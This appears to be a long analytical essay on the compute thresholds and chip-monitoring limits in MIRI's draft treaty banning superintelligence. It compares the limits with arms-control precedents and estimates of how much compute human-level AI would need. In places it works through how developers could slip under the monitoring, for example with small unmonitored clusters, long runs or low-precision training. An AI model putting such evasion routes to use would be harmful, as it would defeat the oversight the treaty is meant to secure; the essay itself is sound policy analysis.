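Article I forbids developing superintelligence by any means. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An AI might meet this definition without surpassing people at every task. An inspector could hardly test safely whether a model meets the definition, and nobody can tell before training whether it will.

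The draft deals with this problem by requiring the parties to presume that anyone who develops AI in violation of the limits in Article IV, without explicit authorisation from the technical body, aims to create superintelligence.

This presumption makes it easier for a state to act under Article XII, which requires credible evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Evidence that the run exceeded the limit and lacked authorisation is enough, so the state doesn't have to show what the developer intended. It would normally begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, but it could go as far as cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

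A company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and had no exception would be in the same legal position as a company trying to build superintelligence. Its government would have five days to explain the project under the dispute procedure, but no clause lets the company rebut the assumption about its aim by showing what the model does. Article XII limits the response by requiring any forceful action to be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews such action afterwards. Those safeguards might spare the company a missile strike.

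A dangerous project below the limits would still violate Article I. But if a developer found a way to build superintelligence with 10^21 FLOP, the presumption would not apply, and other states would have to establish the project's aim from the project itself. In practice, inspectors and anyone deciding whether to use force would therefore rely on the FLOP limits.

The draft is less clear about whether the presumption also applies between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The "limits described in Article IV" could mean only the prohibitions, or also the requirement to obtain approval. On the broader reading, a university that failed to report a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the prohibited amount, would be presumed to be building superintelligence. Negotiators could settle this by naming the thresholds in the clause.

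### Why the limit for unmonitored chips is 16

Article V requires governments to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips and may keep running existing models on them, while inspectors check for prohibited training using methods such as cameras and power measurements.

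Scher and colleagues chose a limit that would make a prohibited run on unmonitored chips impractically slow. In the 8-bit format FP8, an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice its FP16 speed. They assume that a training run achieves 50 percent of this, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The speed of the largest unmonitored cluster is then:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

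At that speed, the cluster takes about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A training run that long would be unprecedented, and MIRI thinks it might be detected.

In one year, however, the same cluster performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, fifty times the Monitored Threshold. The chip limit therefore makes it hard to break the ban on new models above 10^24, but does little to enforce the approval requirement. A developer with 16 chips could breach that requirement after eight days and exceed the post-training limit in about ten weeks. Compliance in this range would depend on honesty, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

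Lowering the chip limit far enough to close this gap would be impractical. To make a run take a full year to reach 10^22 FLOP, the treaty would have to limit unmonitored clusters to about a third of the speed of one H100. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor some home computers.

The two-year figure also assumes training with 8-bit numbers. In FP16 the run would take four years. The draft measures a chip's capacity by multiplying its speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip doesn't count as larger if it can double its speed again by using 4-bit numbers. If developers learned to train well in 4-bit formats, 16 H100-equivalents of such chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year.

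The definition of a cluster has to stop people from presenting one cluster as several smaller ones. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task over any network. A laboratory could keep two servers with eight H100s each in a building without declaring them, but a third server would make all three subject to monitoring. The MIRI draft adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the chips' combined memory to prevent illicit training across several small sites. The companion draft had no such limit.

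The draft has two timetables for finding existing clusters. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Appendix D, which describes the search in more detail, starts with the largest clusters and allows two years for the smallest.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Appendix D: all larger clusters registered by |
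|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

At each size in the table, the deadline comes just before a cluster could finish a prohibited run, but clusters between those sizes could finish before their deadlines. For example, a cluster of 90 H100s needs about 130 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and under Appendix D it might remain unregistered until the second year. Governments would register it in time if they met the 120-day deadline in Article V, but the draft's search plan suggests they might not.

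### Three projects under the rules

The draft is unlikely to affect a hobbyist. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of her own writing, for example, would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or one twenty-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. A single H100 would need 117 days to reach that threshold, and a typical home computer one to three years, so she could not cross it by accident. If she rented chips to cross it deliberately, they would normally be in a large data centre that inspectors already monitor.

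A university group is much closer to the threshold for approval. According to MIRI, 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. If the group wanted to train a model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the run would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 13 days on 16 H100s. Before starting, the group would have to submit its code and data through its government and receive American and Chinese inspectors on campus. It couldn't use a training method that is missing from the approved list, which may defeat the purpose of an academic experiment. Halving the amount of text would reduce the run to 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval, although separate restrictions on research would still apply.

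The third project is a company's adaptation of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could use the model as it is, even though nobody could train such a model under the agreement. It could also train the model further on up to about 4 billion tokens without approval, or up to about 41 billion with approval. Since 41 billion tokens is roughly a quarter of one percent of the text Meta used, the company could teach the model the vocabulary of insurance law but not substantially rebuild it.

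The result is odder if the company starts with a small model. Training Llama 3 8B took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Training it on another 3 trillion tokens would add about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the post-training limit. Yet the total would still be below the 10^24 FLOP that the company could use, with approval, to train a new model from scratch. This happens because the post-training limit is the same for every existing model, however much compute was already spent on training it. Negotiators could fix this by letting small models use whatever remained of the 10^24 FLOP allowance.

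### Do the arms-control precedents fit?

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for a numerical limit, which avoids arguments over words such as "large" or "dangerous". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons. According to the Arms Control Association, they signed the treaty in 1974 and it took effect in 1990, with seismic monitoring, on-site inspections and direct measurements of yield. Scher and colleagues think the treaty at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads.

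The analogy is weaker in what the number measures. Yield measures the energy an explosion releases, which is very close to the effect people fear. A 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974, however much weapon design had improved. Training compute is an input, like the amount of plutonium in a bomb. A better training method gets a more capable model from the same FLOP, just as a better bomb design gets a larger explosion from the same plutonium. The test ban is therefore good evidence that rival states can agree on a numerical limit, but not that a limit on an input will stay effective as methods improve.

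A developer can count operations during a training run and stop before the limit, whereas the designers of a nuclear test couldn't predict its exact yield. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Outsiders had even more trouble determining yields. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported critics' complaint that estimates of Soviet yields were uncertain by a factor of two, so a legal 150-kiloton test might occasionally look like 300 kilotons.

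Even so, the MIRI draft would benefit from a similar allowance for error. The two ways of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a foreign intelligence service working from the hardware might estimate 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that its developer puts at 9 × 10^23. Inspectors on site could usually resolve the difference. If they had no access, the presumption about superintelligence would make a mistaken estimate much more dangerous than it was under the test ban.

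The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer match because it also limited an input. It mainly measured warships by weight, which is only loosely related to fighting power. The treaty let the British Empire build two new capital ships of no more than 35,000 tons each, but required it to give up four named older ships once the new ones were complete (FCDO, 1924). Scher and colleagues cite the treaty to show that states have accepted limits below what they already had.

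The negotiators agreed to measure ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship that was fully manned and loaded with ammunition and stores, but carried no fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, notes that no ship was ever in this condition, but that the definition was a useful compromise between navies with different needs. The FP16 rule is a similar convention. It doesn't have to describe how anyone trains a model, as long as all parties count the same way. Naval Gazing also reports extensive cheating, and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

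The MIRI draft requires nobody to delete a model, whereas the naval powers scrapped dozens of ships under their treaty, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand warheads each. This makes the draft easier to accept, since no country would lose the AI it already uses, and it accounts for the fact that nobody can recall published parameters. It also makes the naval treaty a poor precedent for the effect of a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Stronger models would remain in use after the agreement took effect, so the limit would restrict new training without reducing existing capability.

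### The numbers in the later versions

The thresholds have not changed since November 2025. MIRI repeated all of them in its May 2026 summary, and Koopmanschap and Barten listed the same figures in July. The shorter conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), published on 15 July, keeps 10^22 FLOP, 10^24 FLOP and 16 H100-equivalents. It refers readers to the full report for the draft treaty articles.

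Appendix C of the full report describes how governments might reach the agreement in stages, but it adds no intermediate limits. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs above "agreed thresholds", but the appendix gives no figures for these. They would negotiate the ban at 10^24 FLOP in the third stage and put it into effect in the fourth. The appendix gives no dates for the stages.

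## How did the MIRI authors choose their numbers?

Scher and colleagues call the numbers in their draft a best guess that needs further study. They looked at the models that existed in 2025, judged which had turned out to be harmless, and set the limits low enough to leave a margin for better methods. They didn't calculate how much compute superintelligence would take, because they think nobody knows how. MIRI gave the reasons for the thresholds in a November 2025 post. These are good reasons for a limit well below the largest training runs, but they would support 10^25 FLOP nearly as well as 10^24.

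### Why nobody could calculate the limit

MIRI thinks a threshold should allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. The ideal limit would therefore be just below the point where training becomes dangerous. Nobody knows where that point is, either for superintelligence or for an AI that could do AI research by itself. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts in 2024, also says it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

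Companies use scaling laws to predict from small experiments how a large model will perform. These laws are hard to use for choosing a threshold because they predict pretraining loss rather than abilities, an objection Hooker also raised. Researchers have tried to connect the two, for example by estimating when a model's output would become indistinguishable from a human's, or by comparing compute with benchmark scores. For the second method, the benchmark has to match real-world ability, which MIRI calls notoriously difficult.

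Scaling laws also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, and in 2025 both were improving fast. MIRI thinks reliable predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that progress. So negotiators would have to set the first limit using poor evidence, and could expect better evidence only after the agreement took effect.

### The models on either side of the line

Without a forecast to rely on, the drafters compared their thresholds with existing models.

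| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the Strict Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | 0.01 |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Largest training runs of 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run at the Strict Threshold would cost about a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chips. They assume that the chips achieve half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and that GPT-4 was the first.

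In the full report, Scher and colleagues place the Strict Threshold slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. In the post, MIRI places it far below the frontier. Both descriptions are accurate, because DeepSeek came close to the best models of the time with less than one percent of the compute in the largest runs. The limit is therefore less cautious than it looks. The largest runs used 500 times as much compute as it allows, but a model that was nearly as capable used only three times as much.

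Scher and colleagues base the Monitored Threshold on experience, since models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, although they warn that this could change if research on better methods continues despite the ban. That is a reasonable ground for leaving small runs alone, but it does little to justify a prohibition at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI believes that the much larger frontier models of 2025 weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense either, so experience alone would have allowed the prohibition to start 500 times higher.

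### The driver in the fog

MIRI wants a lower limit partly because frontier models may be close to dangerous abilities. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it repeated in September 2026. MIRI is particularly worried about automated research because a ban on AI research would be harder to verify if many people had a model that could do the research. Tests offer limited reassurance, since testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and test results may not carry over to the real world.

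MIRI uses an analogy to argue that this uncertainty calls for caution. A driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should brake hard, because stopping too late would kill her and stopping too early would only lose her some time.

The analogy supports stopping, but the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would send developers back to a five-hundredth of the training compute they had already reached. A driver who has just covered a stretch of road safely has good reason to think it is solid. To justify reversing, MIRI needs the further premise that better methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous every year. MIRI does hold this premise, and its case for 10^24 FLOP rather than a freeze at the frontier depends on it.

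Reversing also does less harm than the comparison with 2025's largest runs suggests, because people could keep using the models they already have. It would mostly hurt people whom existing models serve badly, such as speakers of languages with little training text, and companies that had not yet trained a large model.

A limit that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high, because no procedure could undo the training of a superintelligence. The technical body could test models trained in the monitored range and raise the threshold if the results were reassuring. If waiting posed a security risk, its Director-General could change a threshold immediately, for up to thirty days, before the United States and China had to agree. But the tests would cover only models below 10^24 FLOP, apart from authorised exceptions, so a decision to allow 10^25 FLOP would again depend on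 extrapolation.

### Testing the argument with expected costs

The table uses invented numbers to show how far the fog argument holds, so only the pattern matters. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that limits of 10^22, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would cause losses of 20, 10, 6 and 3 units in forgone benefits. The expected loss under each limit is the forgone benefits plus 1,000 times the probability that someone causes a catastrophe with a model trained within the limit. Each cell gives the assumed probability, followed by the expected loss.

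| Assumption about the danger | Limit 10^22 | Limit 10^24 | Limit 10^25 | Limit 10^26 | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote at every level | 0%: 20 | 0.1%: 11 | 0.2%: 8 | 0.4%: 7 | 10^26 |
| Rises sharply above 10^25 | 0.1%: 21 | 0.2%: 12 | 0.4%: 10 | 2%: 23 | 10^25 |
| Rises sharply above 10^24 | 0.1%: 21 | 0.2%: 12 | 1%: 16 | 4%: 43 | 10^24 |
| Rises sharply above 10^22 | 1%: 30 | 4%: 50 | 5%: 56 | 6%: 63 | 10^22 |

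The best limit changes by a factor of ten thousand, although no probability in the table is higher than 6 percent. Raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 saves 4 units of benefits, which is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. MIRI's case for the lower limit therefore requires only a small increase in that chance, even if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would probably be safe. The evidence is so poor that few people could confidently rule out such an increase.

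The same asymmetry makes it hard to justify a threshold as high as 10^24. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad, at 10,000 units, then 10^22 and 10^24 tie at 30 units, assuming that danger rises sharply above 10^24. If a catastrophe is even worse than that, 10^22 is the better threshold. Someone who treats human extinction as infinitely bad would have to forbid all training that carried any risk. MIRI avoids this conclusion because it also wants to preserve the benefits of AI and set rules that people can follow. Those aims are sensible, but they make the number depend on how the drafters weigh benefits against risk, and the drafters never assign weights.

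### The two bets

MIRI acknowledges that adopting these thresholds would involve two gambles. One is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available before the agreement. The other is that nobody can do it with 10^22 FLOP, even using algorithms or data that researchers develop illegally afterwards.

The amounts differ because of the inspections. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors with the list of approved methods would presumably notice a new one, so a developer with a secret discovery would have to use it in a smaller run or hide a larger one. MIRI concedes that large hidden clusters would remain a problem, so both bets also depend on inspectors finding the chips.

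The 10^24 threshold looks reasonable if the agreement starts soon, because it only has to be low enough for the methods that exist when the agreement takes effect. Developers had already used 2025 methods with 500 times as much compute without producing a superintelligence. The 10^22 threshold starts with a much larger margin, a factor of 50,000, but every illegal discovery shrinks it. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades. Over that time, whether 10^22 stays low enough would depend almost entirely on how well governments enforce the research ban.

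A developer could start from an existing frontier model and either add up to 10^23 FLOP of approved post-training or use a secret method in a run below 10^22 FLOP. The thresholds are safe only if neither route leads to superintelligence, which is another implicit assumption in the draft. Scher and colleagues recognise the danger in their defence of the research ban, where they warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference could threaten the agreement with little notice.

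### Delay, monitoring and the purpose of the limit

MIRI assumed that the agreement would take effect one to two years after the post. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and added that newer data suggested a much faster fall. Even at the slower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the agreement would match the capability that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025. The training compute of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B falls within that range, so the drafters' buffer below those models would be roughly gone by the time the agreement took effect.

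More than a year has passed without an agreement. Negotiators who wanted the margin MIRI had in mind in November 2025 would have to start with a threshold of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or lower if progress has been faster.

Ease of monitoring favours a higher limit. Inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips working on a run of 10^24. MIRI chose not to give this much weight, and admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. A reader of the post objected that enforcement should be a central consideration. The reader argued that if superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP, or about 28 hours on one H100, no treaty could prevent it, so governments should choose a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing such a limit. The objection is right that lowering the threshold to match the danger works only while the chips involved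 are rare enough to monitor.

The companion draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits unmonitored chips to 16 H100s. Its drafters say in a note that this is twice the number the book gives as clearly safe, but that it is probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to detect, though they would consider lowering the limit to eight. MIRI wanted the Monitored Threshold to be high enough that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident.

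Where to set the limit also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about unemployment might want to prevent any advance on existing models, because even modest improvements could put people out of work. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes today's best models are still some way below the point of danger, but isn't sure, so it recommends keeping new models below the frontier as a precaution.

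For now, the aims of preventing superintelligence and protecting jobs lead to a similar threshold, but later decisions would differ. If tests showed convincingly that models somewhat better than today's were safe, that could justify raising the threshold in a treaty against superintelligence, but not in one meant to protect jobs.

### Starting from the largest runs instead

One reader thought that 16 H100s was too low a limit for unmonitored clusters, and calculated another from the largest training runs, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak and achieves half of that, 16 of them would need:

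5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

That is far longer than any ban is likely to last. Since runs of this size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, a treaty should allow runs with less effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. The reader allowed for a tenfold improvement in methods and wanted an unmonitored cluster to need about 50 years to match a frontier model. This gives a limit of about 64 H100s:

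5 × 10^25 ÷ (64 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 seconds, or about 50 years

Applied to training, the same reasoning would put the prohibition at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the Strict Threshold.

In reply, one of the drafters said that the difference between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 largely explained the disagreement, and that the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast. That correction cuts the reader's figure from 50 years to 25. On the drafters' assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, compared with two years for 16. A treaty that kept the Strict Threshold could hardly leave clusters of 64 unmonitored, so the choice of cluster size depends on the training limit.

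MIRI agrees with the reader that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous enough to prohibit, but they disagree about the margin. The reader's tenfold allowance is too small because methods that improve threefold a year get ten times better in about two years, and the reader wanted protection for 50 years. The allowance makes sense only if the research ban works almost perfectly.

If the research ban failed completely and methods kept improving at that rate, then after about five years, a year of training on 64 H100s could match the largest runs of 2025. A year of training on 16 H100s could do so after a little over six years. The stricter chip limit would therefore gain only about 15 months, so the choice between 16 and 64 matters much less than the research ban.

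The record of frontier training is also weaker evidence than the reader's argument requires. A few large companies carried out the biggest runs, under public scrutiny and with their own safety staff. Many more organisations could own 64 chips, and under the reader's proposal nobody would inspect how they used them. By December 2026 the record included another year of stronger models without a catastrophe, which counts in the reader's favour, but the record would also show no catastrophe shortly before the first one.

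### Far below the lines in existing law

Another reader pointed out that 10^24 FLOP is far below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, so politicians might dismiss a ban on models that current law doesn't class as advanced. The reader suspected that political feasibility, more than safety analysis, had determined the thresholds in current law. The reader also noted that the EU was simplifying its rules and that an executive order by President Trump was undermining SB 53, and thought these developments might persuade people that a stricter halt was necessary. A drafter replied that the post focused on the safety analysis, and hoped that current regulators could use it too.

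The comparison is a weak objection on safety grounds, because the existing laws don't treat everything below their thresholds as safe, and Hooker found no justification for the particular numbers. But the drafters give too little weight to the political objection it raises, because a strict treaty has no effect if nobody signs it.

The invented costs from the earlier table can be combined with the chance that governments adopt a treaty. Suppose that without any agreement the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, roughly the figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, so that having no agreement costs 100 units. Suppose also that danger rises sharply above 10^24 FLOP, the assumption most favourable to MIRI's number. A treaty at 10^24 then costs 12 units, saving 88 compared with no agreement. A treaty at 10^26 saves 57, so it is the better proposal only if governments are at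 least one and a half times as likely to adopt it. A treaty at 10^25, the number already in European law, saves 84, so it would be the better proposal if it raised the chance of adoption from 20 percent to just 21.

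## Is there evidence that a model trained below 10^24 FLOP is safe?

The best evidence is that developers have trained dozens of well-known language models with less than 10^24 FLOP, and none has come close to superintelligence. The strongest of them perform about as well as the leading models of 2023 to early 2025. This record supports a limit of 10^24 FLOP for existing methods, but it is weak evidence about undiscovered ones. Researchers have also used scaling laws and comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would take. Most of these estimates give an amount that would be enough, but a safe limit depends on the minimum that might be enough.

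### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, gives a model's pretraining loss as a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Compute enters through the formula C ≈ 6ND. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the law gives these losses:

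| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 180 billion | 2.15 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.84 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 1.78 |

Epoch AI uses the same law in a forecasting model but lists A as 306, which would lower these losses by 0.04 at most.

By this formula, the loss is only about 7 percent lower for the largest training runs of 2025 (the table's last row) than at the Strict Threshold. A negotiator can't tell from the loss whether the difference matters. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, such as commas and common words. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard reasoning problem, and a better model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent instead of 1 percent. The loss on those tokens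 falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045, a thirtieth of the difference between the table's second and last rows. A dangerous ability could therefore appear with hardly any change in the average loss.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess at how compute translates into human skill. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would make a model about 1.2 standard deviations better within a profession, and would also let the developer run more copies at a higher speed. One basis for the guess is that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams that people take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, a model at the Strict Threshold would be a little over three standard deviations below one from the largest runs of 2025, which is roughly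 the gap between a median professional and the best in a thousand.

But Redwood Research attaches "huge error bars" to the guess. It also estimates, from the correlation between brain size and IQ, 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, which would make the gap between 5 and 16 standard deviations. Scaling laws can be used to rank models trained with the same methods and data, so a harmless large model gives some assurance about smaller ones of the same kind.

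### The brain's computing budget

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a limited amount of computation. To estimate that amount, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts. His main method was to count the signals a computer would have to imitate. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, imitating the whole brain takes about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

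Carlsmith compared this range with other estimates. He scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, derived an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and looked briefly at how much information the brain moves around. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 percent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

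A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant into a fully productive adult. The computation in that time is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This figure equals the Strict Threshold, apparently by coincidence, because MIRI chose its number by looking at existing models. The match is also much less precise than it looks, since over Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning takes between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The low end is the draft's Monitored Threshold, and the high end is a fifth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

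If the estimate is right, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person could reach adult human ability without exceeding the treaty's limit, so the limit may not ensure safety. A machine might need even less compute because, as Carlsmith points out, the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

The warning is less alarming for two reasons. An adult human is far from a superintelligence, although a developer could run many copies of a human-level model. Evolution has also already shaped an infant's brain to learn about faces, objects and language, and developers would have to find substitutes for that through research.

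### How Cotra adjusted the estimate

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed 2020 training methods and considered six hypotheses, of which the human lifetime hypothesis required the least compute. The medians in this table come from Epoch AI's summary of her work.

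| Hypothesis | What it takes as a guide | Median (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Scaling laws for a brain-sized model, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
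| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any hypothesis predicts | None given | 10% |

The lifetime median is ten thousand times higher than 10^24 because Cotra made two adjustments. She first multiplied the estimate by about a thousand, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Her main reason was that artificial systems learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. She also noted that things people build usually take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts.

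Cotra's second adjustment was to rule out low values. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a run that small could produce transformative AI, Cotra argued, some company would already have done it. She therefore set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and discounted values up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime hypothesis's probability.

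By these figures 10^24 FLOP looks very safe, but only with the methods of 2020. Cotra wrote that the requirement might fall below 10^23 FLOP in later years. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of her forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that training efficiency had improved about threefold a year, whereas she had expected about 30 percent a year. Six years of threefold gains would lower the lifetime median from 10^28 to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition and had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

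According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the forecast's model held up well, but one wrong parameter made advanced AI look decades further away than it now seems. A negotiator who had used the forecast in 2020 to set a treaty's compute limit would have set it much too high.

Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method while accepting most criticisms of it. A rough bound is useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for advanced AI this century. But a treaty needs a lower bound on the compute required, and the only lower bound in Cotra's work comes from the argument that nobody had built transformative AI yet.

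### Could another method need far less?

Steven Byrnes disputes that argument in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumes, for the sake of discussion, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually work it out. Companies couldn't have used an algorithm that nobody had worked out yet, so their failure to build transformative AI by 2020 is no evidence that it takes more compute than they had. Such an algorithm would presumably also learn from as little data as a person does, which would remove Cotra's main reason for multiplying by a thousand.

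Byrnes thinks the multiplication also counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's work into computer operations. He expects that a mature brain-like program would need much less compute than the brain estimate suggests. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity around a loop. Instead of simulating every neuron and connection, a computer could calculate a sine wave with one line of code. On his assumptions, he thinks there is a more than 25 percent chance that training a brain-like program would cost less than $10 million.

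Byrnes's double-counting objection is only partly right, because Cotra's factor also covers the extra data that artificial systems need, which Carlsmith's estimate does not include. Byrnes removes the need for that data by assuming an algorithm that learns like a brain, though he says he doesn't fully believe his assumptions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether such an algorithm exists and whether anyone will find it. If someone found one that needed a hundredth of the brain's operations, training would take 10^22 FLOP and would go unmonitored under the MIRI draft.

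Yudkowsky also rejected the biological comparisons. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant, and he argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift had occurred by 2026 and that scaling laws had mostly held. But it also judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect advanced AI sooner than Cotra did.

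Six years without a new approach is some evidence that one won't appear next year. It is much weaker evidence that none will appear over the decades a treaty may have to last, especially if AI systems help with the search. Redwood Research guesses that in the first year after AI takes over all the research at a leading company, better software alone could have the same effect as a millionfold increase in compute. If so, a training run at the Strict Threshold could match a 10^30 FLOP run that used the old methods.

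### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) uses the scaling law, rather than a comparison with the brain, to estimate when a model's writing would become indistinguishable from an expert's. The idea is that if no judge can tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be able to do the science.

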